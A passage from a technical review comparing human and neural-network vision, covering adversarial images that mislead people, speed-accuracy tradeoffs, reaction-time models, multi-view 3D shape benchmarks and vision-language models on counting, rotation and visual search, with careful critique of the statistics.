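where δᵢ is the change to one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Their pictures had 150,528 such values, so a total of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255. This is within the range of the other two experiments, though an individual pixel could change much more. For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues note that attacks on networks typically use totals of 3 or less, and that two unrelated photographs are about 130 apart.

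The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 ms with no mask, then chose from nine animal names with no time limit. They were wrong 11.6% of the time on clean pictures and 13.4% of the time on pictures with random noise of size 30. Changes designed with an ordinary network had a very weak effect. But with changes of the same size designed with a robustly trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers designed changes to make people choose a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing.

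This is by far the strongest evidence that people can misname an altered photograph. It also comes closest to supporting the claim that people are as fragile as networks, but only when the networks are robustly trained. People were misled as often as a second robustly trained network only when the change was about twice as large. Ordinary networks fail after far smaller changes, which hardly affect people. People might still be more fragile than the experiment suggests, because researchers cannot search for the changes that most affect a particular person's brain.

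If a program has changed a photograph of a dog until nearly everyone sees a frog, people who call it a frog may be right. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that attacks on robust networks can change what people see in this way, even when the changes to the picture are fairly small. Three of the researchers and the chat model GPT-4 labelled 2,629 tiny pictures that had fooled a very robust network, with ε = 8. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the original kind of object. In 39% of those, most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network. A robust network probably leaves an attacker few options except to make the picture really look like something else. If so, people and the network are both responding to what the altered picture now shows, and it is misleading to call either of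 them "fragile".

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extended the method from people's answers to the responses of cells in monkeys' visual cortex.

People and robust networks can be sensitive to the same changes yet sort pictures into categories differently. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust classifiers confidently disagree. For example, one would choose "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two names with no time limit. The study's four classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

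The average agreement had to be near 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and each person had to choose one of their answers. The experiment could have found a classifier that agreed with people much more than the others did, but it did not. Better evidence of a mismatch comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

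### Whether longer viewing removes the effect

In their talk, Elsayed and colleagues said that the effect on people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing, but they had little evidence for this. Four of the six people who briefly saw one altered picture of a spider called it a snake, while none of the 13 people who answered an email survey about the same picture did. For the other pictures, the researchers relied mainly on their own impression that the objects were still recognizable.

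Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the test with cats and dogs on 50 people who had no time limit. They misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The difference of 4.6 points is within the range of 4 to 9 points found with brief exposures. It is too imprecise to show whether the effect shrinks with more viewing time, but the effect does not vanish. The researchers suggest that the changes may partly have hidden useful features of the animals, which looking longer cannot restore.

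Gaziv and colleagues tested exposures from 17 to 800 ms, using changes of size 20. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people's error rates stayed largely stable, with at most a modest increase at the shortest exposures. This is good evidence that people do no better with 800 ms than with 200 ms. It is weaker evidence about very short processing times, because no mask followed the pictures and so even the 17 ms condition gave people a fair amount of visual input.

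Elsayed and colleagues thought that feedback in the brain might protect people who have unlimited time to look. They also considered that such people might be just as vulnerable, but to different pictures from the ones that fool feedforward networks. Feedback may well help, but it cannot account for most of the difference between people and ordinary networks. When people saw the pictures for only 63 ms, with a mask, their accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points, while the two test networks lost more than 70 points on the same pictures.

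## Counterparts of viewing time inside a model

A feedforward network does the same amount of computation on every image, so it has no viewing time or reaction time to compare with a person's. Researchers therefore have to choose a quantity inside the model to stand in for time. The table lists the main candidates.

| Stand-in for time | What the researcher counts |
|---|---|
| Recurrent steps | How many times the network repeats the same layers |
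| Early exits | How far the image travels before a small classifier partway through the network answers |
| Layers until the answer settles | The earliest layer from which the network's answer no longer changes |
| Arithmetic operations | The additions and multiplications the network performs before answering |
| Accumulated evidence | How many noisy samples the model collects before its evidence for one answer reaches a threshold |

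The layer count is what Baldock and colleagues call prediction depth. Unlike recurrent steps and early exits, it can't show how accurate a network would be if it had to answer early, because it describes a network that always runs to its last layer.

All of these are closer to reaction time than to exposure duration, because a network receives the whole picture even if it stops early, while a short exposure limits what a person receives. Mayo and colleagues doubt that the number of steps is the right counterpart of viewing time, even for recurrent networks.

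### People answering at a beep

*SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by leaving the picture on the screen and limiting the time to answer. It tested people and four kinds of network on the same ImageNet photographs and measured the speed-accuracy tradeoff in each.

In each trial, the person clicked on a cross in the middle of the screen. A photograph then appeared above 16 buttons labelled with names such as "airplane", "knife" and "oven", and the person had to click one when a beep sounded. After 50 practice trials, each person did five blocks of 210 trials. The beep came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the photograph, and the delay stayed the same within a block. About half of the people started with the shortest delay and half with the longest. One experiment used colour and grey photographs, another added noise to grey ones, and a third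 blurred colour ones.

When people choose when to answer, as in ordinary reaction-time measurements, they take longer over hard pictures, so their slow answers can be less accurate than their fast ones even though extra time helps. The beep solves this problem because the difficulty of a picture doesn't affect how long the person gets.

The researchers excluded 45 of the 193 online participants because more than half of their answers came over 100 ms before or after the beep. The other 148 became more accurate with more time in every condition. Their accuracy ranged from the chance level of 6.25% to about 75%, and was even higher in the practice trials, which had no beep.

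The low end of these curves probably reflects people's hands as much as their vision. The journal version, by Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, estimates that planning and making a response takes several hundred milliseconds. At the 500 ms beep, the average answer came more than 100 ms away from the beep. When someone missed the time window altogether, the researchers filled in a random category. Suppose a person recognizes 75% of the photographs but manages to click in time on only 40% of trials. The recorded accuracy would be

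0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 6.25% = 33.75%,

although the person recognized just as many pictures as before. The researchers report similar results when they left out the missed trials. That deals with the random answers, but not with people who clicked the wrong button in a hurry.

### Four networks that can answer early

Subramanian and colleagues chose networks that can each give five answers to the same picture, using more computation for each one.

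- **ConvRNN** is a recurrent network that repeats its layers for more cycles. It is the type that Spoerer and colleagues had proposed in 2020 as a model of human reaction times.
- **MSDNet** is a feedforward network with five exits spaced along it.
- **SCAN** has four exits, each of which learns which features to attend to, and a fifth answer that combines them.
- **CNet** is a cascaded network. Its blocks of layers all work at once and pass on partial results, so the signal reaching the last block becomes more complete with each step. The researchers also tested a serial version, in which each answer simply uses one more block than the answer before.

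They paired the five answers with the five beeps and compared people and networks in three ways. The first was the curve-fit error, which is the typical distance between the two accuracy curves:

*e* = √(Σ (*h*ₜ − *m*ₜ)² / 5),

where *h*ₜ is a person's accuracy at beep *t* and *m*ₜ is the network's accuracy at step *t*. They calculated this for each level of noise or blur and averaged the results. If a person scores 10, 30, 50, 60 and 70% and a network scores 50, 60, 65, 68 and 70%, the error is about 24 points, even though both end at the same accuracy.

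The researchers also calculated a separate curve for each of the 16 categories and correlated the networks' curves with people's. They measured steepness by fitting an S-shaped curve, 1 − exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ), to the accuracies and averaging how sharply it bends.

The cascaded networks matched people most closely. Both versions had low curve-fit errors, and they were the only networks whose category curves had a correlation above 0.5 with people's. The category "oven", which covers microwaves, grills and wood-fired ovens in ImageNet's 16-category version, was among the worst matches. MSDNet was almost as accurate at its first exit as at its last, and SCAN improved slowly over a small range. The recurrent network did worst overall in the journal version. Making SCAN and MSDNet larger or smaller hardly changed their fit.

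No network matched the steepness of the human curves, though the parallel cascade came closest. The human curves were about equally steep at every level of noise and blur, while the steepness of most networks' curves varied between 2-fold and 100-fold. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that hurrying reduces people's accuracy by about the same amount whether the task is easy or hard.

That pattern could also come from the time people need to click. If someone fails to reach the button on 60% of trials, accuracy falls by a similar proportion for clear and blurred pictures, and the curves have much the same shape. Clicking time may also explain why categories differed only at the longer delays, although the researchers expected accuracy to level off earlier for easy categories than for hard ones. Repeating the experiment with spoken answers, or with four buttons instead of 16, would show how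 much of the constant steepness comes from vision.

The most useful result for robustness is the networks' accuracy, which Subramanian and colleagues express as a share of people's accuracy without a time limit. The cascaded networks matched people on clean photographs, but with noise or blur their best accuracy fell to as little as 20% of this baseline, while people's best timed accuracy never fell below 40%. A network can therefore reproduce the gradual rise in human accuracy and still be far less robust than people.

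### Why the cascaded networks fit best

The researchers trained the cascaded networks to improve gradually, which none of the other networks had to do. An ordinary exit learns to give the correct label. In the cascaded networks, the target for the answer at step *t* is a mixture of the network's own later answers and the correct label:

*y*ₜ = (1 − λ) Σ λⁱ⁻¹ *ŷ*ₜ₊ᵢ + λᵀ⁻ᵗ *y*, summed over *i* = 1 to *T* − *t*,

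where *y* is the correct label, *ŷ*ₜ₊ᵢ is the network's answer *i* steps later, *T* is the number of steps, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With five steps and λ = 0.5, the correct label makes up only 6% of the target for the first answer, but half of the target for the fourth and all of it for the fifth. The early answers are under less pressure to be right, so accuracy can start low and rise.

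The serial version fit the human data nearly as well as the parallel one. Both used these targets, so the training method probably matters more than the cascade. Training MSDNet with the same targets would test this directly.

The recurrent network's poor result is weak evidence against recurrence, because its recurrent layers may not have been trained on this task. According to the 2022 supplement, the researchers started from an already trained version of the network and retrained only its last layers, but both papers also describe all the networks as trained from scratch.

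The fit also depends on what stands in for time. The 2022 abstract gives arithmetic operations as the counterpart of reaction time, but the curves are plotted against step number. In 2025, Subramanian and colleagues found that the two measures had a correlation of 0.94 for the recurrent network and 0.96 for the cascaded ones, but only 0.72 for MSDNet and 0.70 for SCAN. They describe all of these relationships as nearly linear, but with five points, a network that used the same number of operations for each of its first four answers and ten times as many for the fifth would have a correlation of 0.71. For MSDNet and SCAN, a curve plotted against operations could therefore look quite different from one plotted against steps.

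The first two beeps are 400 ms apart and the rest are 200 ms apart, so the step from a network's first answer to its second represents twice as much human time as any later step.

### Reading a reaction time from a model

The experimenter uses a beep to set when people answer. To predict ordinary reaction times, where people choose when to answer, a model needs its own rule for when to stop.

Spoerer and colleagues used the simplest rule. They trained a recurrent network for a fixed number of steps, then let it stop as soon as its confidence passed a threshold:

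*RT* = the smallest *t* for which *c*(*t*) ≥ θ,

where *c*(*t*) is the network's confidence at step *t* and θ is the threshold. Suppose its confidence in "chair" is 0.60 and then 0.92 for an upright chair, but 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.91 for a toppled one. With a threshold of 0.9, the network answers after two steps for the upright chair and four for the toppled one. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 brings the second answer forward to step three, at a greater risk of error. The same network can thus trade speed for accuracy without any retraining.

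Their network explained people's reaction times well on a task with two answers, animate or inanimate. Subramanian and colleagues object that someone can learn a cue that separates two groups without recognizing any of the objects.

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*. The usual way of training recurrent networks limits the number of steps because it has to keep every step in memory. A network with eight steps can produce only eight different reaction times. They used a training method that needs less memory and pushes the network towards a stable state, and ran the network for 40 steps or more.

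They also replaced the stopping rule. Their network reports at every step how much evidence it has for each answer, and therefore how uncertain it is. The model's reaction time is the area under the uncertainty curve:

ξ = ∫ ε(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *T*,

where ε(*t*) is the uncertainty at time *t*. If uncertainty stays at 1 for 5 of the 40 steps and then drops to 0.1, the area is 5 + 3.5 = 8.5. If it drops only after 20 steps, the area is 22.

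Goetschalckx and colleagues trained the network only on correct answers, never on human reaction times, and tested it on four tasks. The correlation with people's reaction times was 0.31 both for judging whether two dots lie on the same object and for predicting which basket a falling ball will land in. They had no human reaction times for the mazes they showed the network, but it stayed uncertain for longer when the path was longer, as people do.

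The task closest to object recognition was deciding whether a scene was natural or man-made. On that task, the correlation was only 0.19, so the model accounted for less than 4% of the variation in people's times. The network classified 73% of the scenes correctly.

The area is an imperfect measure of time, because a large area can mean either that the network needed many steps or that more steps would not have helped. Some ambiguous pictures leave the network uncertain through the last step, and these get the largest areas. Minimum viewing times separate the two cases, because a picture that people cannot recognize even in 10 seconds gets no minimum viewing time.

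### Models that accumulate noisy evidence

Psychologists have long modelled reaction time as the time a person takes to accumulate enough noisy evidence for a decision. The running total drifts towards one answer or another, and the person responds when it reaches a boundary. These models fit human data well, but traditionally researchers had to supply the strength of the evidence, because the models could not take a picture as input.

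RTNet, a network published in 2024, can vary the number of passes it makes over a picture before responding. As Subramanian and colleagues describe it, the network draws new random weights for each pass. Each pass gives slightly different evidence for the possible answers, and the network responds when the total for one of them reaches a threshold. On handwritten digits, its reaction times correlated strongly with people's, and it matched them better than the cascaded network did. RTify, also from 2024, is a method for aligning deep networks with human decisions.

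*Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which the noise comes from simulated nerve cells. A network turns a picture of a digit into firing rates for 128 cells, which fire at random, on average at those rates. A second network takes the total number of spikes so far and gives a probability for each digit. The model answers when the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, falls below a threshold.

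The model reproduces several features of human responses. Its reaction times are mostly short, with a tail of long ones that is less pronounced for hard digits. It responds more slowly when there are more options, roughly in line with Hick's law. A stricter threshold makes its answers slower and more accurate. But Johnson and colleagues did not fit the model to human data, so the agreement is only in the general pattern.

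These models explain why people hesitate and why hurrying causes errors, but their extra time removes noise that their designers put in. It does not add a new way of interpreting a difficult picture, which matters for robustness. If a cell fires at an average rate *r*, the number of spikes after time *t* is about *rt*, with a typical random error of √(*rt*). The error relative to the count is 1/√(*rt*), so waiting four times as long halves it. Waiting longer only makes the estimate of the firing rates more accurate, and the first network fixed those rates as soon as the picture appeared. If that network gives a 4 with a closed top the same rates as a 9, waiting longer will not separate them. RTNet has a similar limit, because more passes only average over the same random weights.

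### Difficulty as a common cause

The time a model takes can correlate with people's reaction times even if the two work differently, because blurred, cluttered and ambiguous pictures slow people down and also keep almost any reasonable model uncertain for longer. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of similar processing than it seems.

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* examines this problem most directly. Its recurrent networks run for five steps and combine the answers from all of them, giving each step a weight that depends on the picture. The time used is the average step number under those weights:

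time used = Σ *w*ₜ *t*.

A network that puts 70% of its weight on step 2 and 30% on step 5 uses 2.9 steps on average. Training penalizes both wrong answers and the time used, so the network learns to rely on later steps only when they reduce errors enough to outweigh the added time penalty.

The researchers compared the average time used by 100 such networks with people's median reaction times on 10,000 tiny pictures. The correlation was 0.299. They then controlled for difficulty, using people's disagreement about each label. The formula is

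*r*′ = (*r*ₘₕ − *r*ₘ_d *r*ₕ_d) / √((1 − *r*ₘ_d²)(1 − *r*ₕ_d²)),

where m stands for the model's time, h for human reaction time and d for disagreement. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.565 with human time but only 0.156 with the model's time. The controlled correlation was 0.258, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.241 to 0.276. Using the share of people who chose the correct label as the measure of difficulty gave 0.260.

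Difficulty, as measured by disagreement over labels, accounts for little of the match. But everyone chose the same label for 36% of the pictures, so they all count as equally easy by this measure. Some must still be harder to see than others, which could explain why the correlation persists within this group. Minimum viewing time would be a better control because it distinguishes between pictures that everyone eventually gets right.

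The human times are also a crude measure of recognition because they include the time people took to click on one of ten labels arranged around the picture. Clicking probably took up about a second of the typical 1 to 2 seconds. The correlation was 0.150 among the pictures with a median time below 1.5 seconds, which made up about 60% of the total.

The networks also took more steps on damaged pictures, but the extra time helped little. When a grey square covered 20% of each picture, the average time rose from 2.73 to 2.87 steps, but accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.7%. The networks had never seen covered pictures in training, so they had learned to take more steps on unclear pictures but not how to use those steps to handle this kind of damage.

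Shallow networks made different mistakes from deep ones, but networks that used more time made much the same mistakes as those that used less. This suggests that extra steps do not change how these networks process images. A heavy penalty on time lowered accuracy from 88% to 85% in networks with plenty of layers and channels, but from 54% to 38% in the most restricted ones. Extra steps therefore seem to make up for a lack of size, which is useful on a small device but is not the same as helping networks handle unfamiliar views.

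### Whether more computation helps on slow images

The photographs with known minimum viewing times allow a more direct test. If a network's later exits correspond to a longer look, they should help most on the images that people need more time to recognize. Mayo and colleagues tested each of MSDNet's five exits separately. The table again compares the 17 ms and 10-second groups, with gaps in percentage points.

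| MSDNet exit | ObjectNet accuracy, quick | ObjectNet accuracy, slow | Robustness gap, quick | Robustness gap, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3% | 10.7% | 33.5 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 15.9% | 27.0 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 70.9% | 22.3% | 21.0 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 76.9% | 21.7% | 15.0 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 73.5% | 22.3% | 20.9 | 29.9 |

Accuracy rose by 28 points from the first exit to the last on quick ObjectNet images, but by less than 12 on slow ones. The robustness gap shrank on quick images and grew on slow ones, and the same happened in most families as the networks got larger.

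Percentage points exaggerate the difference, since accuracy on slow images roughly doubled from a very low start. The odds of a correct classification rose 3.4-fold for quick images and 2.4-fold for slow ones, so more computation still helped more on quick images, but by a smaller margin.

Most people need longer than 250 ms to recognize the slow images, so their improvement comes late. MSDNet's improvement on these images came entirely in its first three exits. The last two added nothing, and on quick images they added only about three correct answers on 117 photographs. The network seems to have had little left to gain from its later layers on either kind of image, which makes it a poor model of someone who keeps looking until the object becomes clear.

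The recurrent network CORnet-S did no better than two feedforward networks, ResNet-50 and the much smaller ResNet-18. It correctly classified 75.2% of the quick ObjectNet images and 20.3% of the slow ones, compared with 80.3% and 27.0% for ResNet-50 and 76.1% and 20.6% for ResNet-18. The gap between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 on the slow images is only about 23 of 345 photographs, so its exact size is uncertain. The figures do rule out a large advantage for CORnet-S on slow images.

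Neither result isolates the effect of extra computing time. MSDNet's later exits have more layers and more learned weights, so they differ from the early ones in what they have learned as well as in how long they compute. Mayo and colleagues report only one score for CORnet-S, so it is unclear whether running it for more steps would have helped. Their fine-tuning may also have lowered both networks' accuracy on ObjectNet.

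Two versions of CLIP from the same tables suggest that extra computation can help a great deal when it is used to analyze the picture in finer detail. ViT-B/32 cuts a photograph into 49 patches, and ViT-B/16 cuts it into 196. The networks are otherwise almost the same size, so ViT-B/16 does roughly four times as much computation. Its accuracy was only 3.4 points higher on quick ObjectNet images, but 14.8 points higher on slow ones (48.4% compared with 33.6%), and its slow-image gap was 3.8 points instead of 15.0.

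The largest CLIP showed no such benefit. Its 336-pixel version divides each image into 576 patches and its 224-pixel version into 256, but both classified 70.1% of the slow ObjectNet images correctly. The photographs in the experiment were 224 pixels wide, so enlarging them added computation but no detail.

Each CLIP version uses the same amount of computation on every image, so these results don't show that a network benefits from spending more computation on hard images. A better experiment would train a single recurrent network, run it for different numbers of steps with the same weights, and plot its accuracy separately for each viewing-time group. If steps correspond to viewing time, accuracy on images that people need longer to recognize should keep rising after accuracy on quickly recognized images has levelled off.

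### Training on people's reaction times

Most of the models above learn to give correct answers, and researchers compare their timing with people's afterwards. Another approach is to train the network on human reaction times. These would give the network information that the labels lack about how hard each picture is for people to recognize.

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) uses data from an online game. Players see a group of birds and press the arrow key for the direction the middle one is pointing, ignoring the birds around it. People are slower and less accurate when the other birds point a different way. The researchers chose 75 people who had each played at least 25,000 trials, and trained a separate model for each on the pictures that person saw and their answers and reaction times.

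Each model has a network with seven layers, which turns the picture into four rates of evidence, one for each direction. Four totals then race towards a threshold. The response time is

*RT* = *t*₀ + (*b* − *a*)/*v*,

where *b* is the threshold, *a* and *v* are the starting point and rate of the winning total, and *t*₀ covers everything else, such as pressing the key. With a threshold of 1, a start at 0.2, a rate of 2 per second and a *t*₀ of 0.2 seconds, the response comes after 0.6 seconds. The starting points and rates vary randomly from trial to trial, so the same picture can produce different times and sometimes a wrong answer. Training adjusts the network and the race together until the person's actual responses become as probable as possible.

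On pictures held back from training, the models matched their players closely, with correlations across the 75 pairs of 0.99 for average reaction time and 0.91 for accuracy. The models also reproduced how much the other birds slowed each player down, with a correlation of 0.77.

The models failed to match people on one aspect of timing. When the birds pointed in different directions, people made more errors on their fastest responses, while the models made more on their slowest. Jaffe and colleagues suggest this is because the models' visual processing does not change over time. The network produces its rates of evidence once and never revises them, whereas a person may at first be misled by the surrounding birds and then correct that first impression.

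This training did not aim to make the models more accurate. A model that fits a careless player well makes that player's mistakes, and the 0.91 correlation reflects errors as much as skill. The game also has only four answers and one kind of picture, so the results cannot show whether reaction times would make a photograph classifier more robust. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a classifier on the same labelled photographs, one with the real reaction times and one with those times shuffled among the photographs, and compare them on slow ObjectNet images. The shuffled copy is needed because the altered training procedure alone might improve the classifier.

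## Response times on visual tasks that take people seconds

Some visual judgments, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same chair from different sides, take people several seconds even when every object is in plain view. For these tasks, researchers usually leave the pictures on the screen and measure reaction time. They can then check whether models fail on the items that take people longer.

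### Finding the odd one out

Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called MOCHI in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*. A person sees three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and has to pick the odd one out. In one variant, the person picks which of two pictures shows the same object as a third. The objects include chairs, lamps and computer-generated shapes without names. The two objects being compared are often of the same kind, such as two lamps, so recognizing the kind doesn't help.

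More than 500 people gave 35,000 answers to about 2,000 sets of pictures. Bonnen and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect performance 100%. On this scale people scored 78%, while the best model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%. There were three pictures to choose from, so these scores correspond to about 85% and 63% correct. The CLIP models scored between 23% and 33%. Three networks trained to fill in missing parts of pictures did no better than chance.

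The networks processed each picture separately. A simple classifier then compared the networks' outputs to predict which pictures showed the same object.

Bonnen and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, say that people's advantage on 3D shape disappears when they see the images for less than 100 ms. In one of these experiments, the one with unusual poses, people given 40 ms scored about as well as vision networks. MOCHI did not vary the viewing time, and a brief exposure would leave people no time to move their eyes between the three pictures.

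People took longer over the sets that DINOv2 tended to get wrong. The correlation between their reaction time and the network's accuracy was −0.29. But people were also less accurate on the sets they were slow on (−0.52), and their accuracy had a correlation of 0.35 with the network's. One can use these three figures to estimate how much of the link remains among sets that people find equally hard:

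(−0.29 + 0.52 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.52²)(1 − 0.35²)) = −0.13.

Reaction time alone accounts for about 8% of the variation in the network's accuracy, but for less than 2% after controlling for people's accuracy. Even that remainder may partly reflect how hard the sets are for both people and the network, because people's accuracy, based on about 17 answers per set, is only a rough measure of difficulty.

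### A network trained on many views

Bonnen and colleagues suggested that vision models lack the slower part of human shape perception, in which people look at one feature after another and combine what they see. A later result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (February 2026) tested a network called VGGT on MOCHI. VGGT had been trained on sets of pictures, each showing one scene from several positions, to predict where the camera had been, how far away each part of the scene was, and how uncertain those distance estimates were.

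The researchers did not train VGGT on the odd-one-out task. They showed it the pictures in pairs and measured its certainty for each pair. Two views of the same object should fit together well and produce higher certainty, so they took the picture whose pairs had the lowest certainty as the odd one out. VGGT scored 83.0% on the rescaled measure and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, which supplies VGGT's first stage of processing, scored 28.5% on its own.

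That last comparison exaggerates the benefit of the new training. In the 2024 study, DINOv2-Large reached 40% when a trained classifier compared its outputs. VGGT also processes two pictures together, so its advantage could come from what it learned, from comparing the pictures directly, or from both. VGGT was the only one of several multi-view networks to match people.

Still, VGGT processes each pair in a single pass, without eye movements or extra time for hard pairs. A model therefore doesn't need to work longer on hard cases to make judgments that take a person three or four seconds. VGGT's many layers may perform some of the computation that people carry out over time, much as a deep feedforward network can imitate a recurrent one.

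### What binning does to a correlation

The researchers used the first of VGGT's 24 main layers from which its answer stayed correct, a form of prediction depth, as a stand-in for reaction time. People were slower on trials that the network solved in later layers. Their average time ranged from 3.24 seconds in the fastest group of trials to 4.24 seconds in the slowest. It rose by about 31 ms per layer, with a correlation of 0.80.

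This is a correlation between group averages. The researchers first sorted the trials into bins according to the layer and averaged people's times within each bin. Averaging cancels out most of what makes individual trials fast or slow for other reasons, so the correlation rises even though the layer predicts any single trial no better than before. If the trials are spread evenly over the bins and the trend is a straight line, then

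*R*² = *r*² / (*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*m*),

where *r* is the correlation between single trials, *m* the number of trials in each bin and *R* the correlation between bins. The table gives *R* for some possible values.

| Correlation between single trials | With 10 trials per bin | With 80 trials per bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The published statistics are consistent with 19 bins and about 1,500 trials, or roughly 80 trials per bin. A correlation of about 0.15 across single trials would then be enough to produce the reported correlation of 0.80 across bin averages. The layer would explain 63% of the differences between bin averages but only about 2% of those between single trials. Binning is a reasonable way to show that an average trend exists, but the 0.80 does not measure how well the network predicts the time people need for a particular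 set of pictures.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.159 after controlling for the network's confidence, and treats this as evidence that the layer captures more than difficulty. But confidence measures how hard a trial was for VGGT, and two trials with equal confidence can differ in how hard they are for people. Controlling for people's accuracy would be a stricter test. The paper acknowledges in its discussion that the match with human timing may reflect shared difficulty.

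### Geometry, counting and rotation

Vision-language models have also failed on tasks that take people longer. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL on three tasks:

- **Geometric concepts.** Five of six drawings follow a rule, such as a line touching a circle at one point, and the sixth breaks it. There were 37 rules of varying complexity.
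- **Counting.** A picture contains one to eight irregular shapes, which either overlap or stand apart, and which either share one colour or all have different colours.
- **Mental rotation.** Two letters appear at different angles, and the viewer decides whether they are the same letter or mirror images.

In all three tasks, the models were less accurate where people were slower. The correlation between human reaction time and model accuracy was −0.73 for geometric concepts, −0.97 for counting and −0.88 for rotation.

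These are also correlations between averages. The first covers 37 rules, and the reported significance levels are consistent with eight points for counting and ten for rotation. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily with the number of shapes will have a correlation close to 1 or −1. The −0.97 therefore shows that adding shapes slows people down and lowers the models' accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether the two effects have the same cause.

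Budny and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' lack of visual serial processing, the ability to deal with the parts of a picture one after another. A person can count overlapping shapes by attending to each in turn. A model can also work in steps when it writes out its reasoning, but those steps are words. They help if the model can refer to each shape separately, as in "the red one, then the blue one", and help much less if all the shapes are red.

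To test this, the researchers also ran o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which are trained to reason before answering. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | People | Four models answering directly | Three reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric concepts | 78.2% | 66.9% | 76.2% |
| Counting, apart, one colour | 98.7% | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Counting, apart, different colours | 98.5% | 91.3% | 99.7% |
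| Counting, overlapping, one colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Counting, overlapping, different colours | 71.8% | 61.7% | 72.1% |
| Mental rotation | 79.6% | 56.7% | 58.1% |

The reasoning models nearly matched people on geometric concepts and matched or beat them on shapes with different colours. They remained far behind on overlapping shapes of one colour, and on rotation, where guessing would score 50%.

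The account's assumption that people keep their accuracy by taking more time is only partly true. When shapes of one colour overlapped, accuracy fell by about 29 points for people and by 41 for the models answering directly. People were also told in the geometry task's instructions that speed was essential, so they might have scored higher than 78.2% if they had felt free to take their time.

The effect of colour is better evidence for the account. When overlapping shapes had different colours, the accuracy of the models answering directly rose by about 18 points, while people's accuracy and reaction times did not change significantly. Because people found both kinds of picture about equally hard, a general difference in difficulty cannot easily explain the models' improvement. Human reaction time also did not predict this difference, which was one of the largest in the models' accuracy.

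### Models from 2026

Newer models no longer fail on some tasks that slow people down. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. People find such a target nearly every time, but each extra letter in the picture slows them by about 9 ms when the target is present and 26 ms when it is absent. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, while guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both right 98% of the time.

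Not all of the newer models needed written reasoning to do this. GPT-5.5 wrote more before answering when there were more letters, and the length of its reasoning correlated at 0.73 with people's reaction times across 16 averages. Opus 4.8 could vary how much it reasoned and usually wrote almost nothing. When Wick removed the colour cue by asking for a black T among black Ls, Opus 4.8 was still right at every number of letters, using three or four tokens (words or parts of words) per answer.

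Opus 4.8 failed on a task that people find easy. Asked whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones, it answered correctly on only 51 of 100 pictures without a tilted bar, while GPT-5.5 got all 100 right. Earlier research found that people notice a tilted bar immediately, so these pictures would have counted as easy by human reaction time. The wording may have contributed to the errors, since the question about tilted bars used a different word from the question in the reverse task, where Opus 4.8 made few mistakes.

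Both models also counted up to four Ts among as many as 32 letters, with 97% and 99% accuracy. Wick contrasts this with people, who tend to miss further targets after finding the first, but Wick collected no human answers for this task. The test never required counting past four and did not include the overlapping shapes that the reasoning models of 2025 had failed on.

Results on 3D tasks are less encouraging. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) included a mental rotation test on which people scored only 46.4% for turns of 90 degrees. Eight models scored between 3.5% and 40.1%. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3.5 models of several sizes scored about 35% to 39% on a three-choice task with mixtures of shapes, whether or not they reasoned first. Without reasoning, several of the smaller models appear to have given the same answer to every question. Longer reasoning is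 unlikely to help a model that has not extracted the shapes from the picture.

### Measuring the time or only limiting it

A slow response does not always mean that people needed a long look. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (November 2026) describes an occlusion experiment in which people saw a photograph partly covered by stripes for 150 ms, then a mask, then an uncovered photograph for 150 ms. They had up to three seconds to say whether the two objects were of the same kind. The stripes were black or took their colour from the object or the surrounding scene.

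| Stripes | Accuracy | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 457 ms |
| Black | 87.4% | 485 ms |
| Colour of the object | 87.1% | 487 ms |
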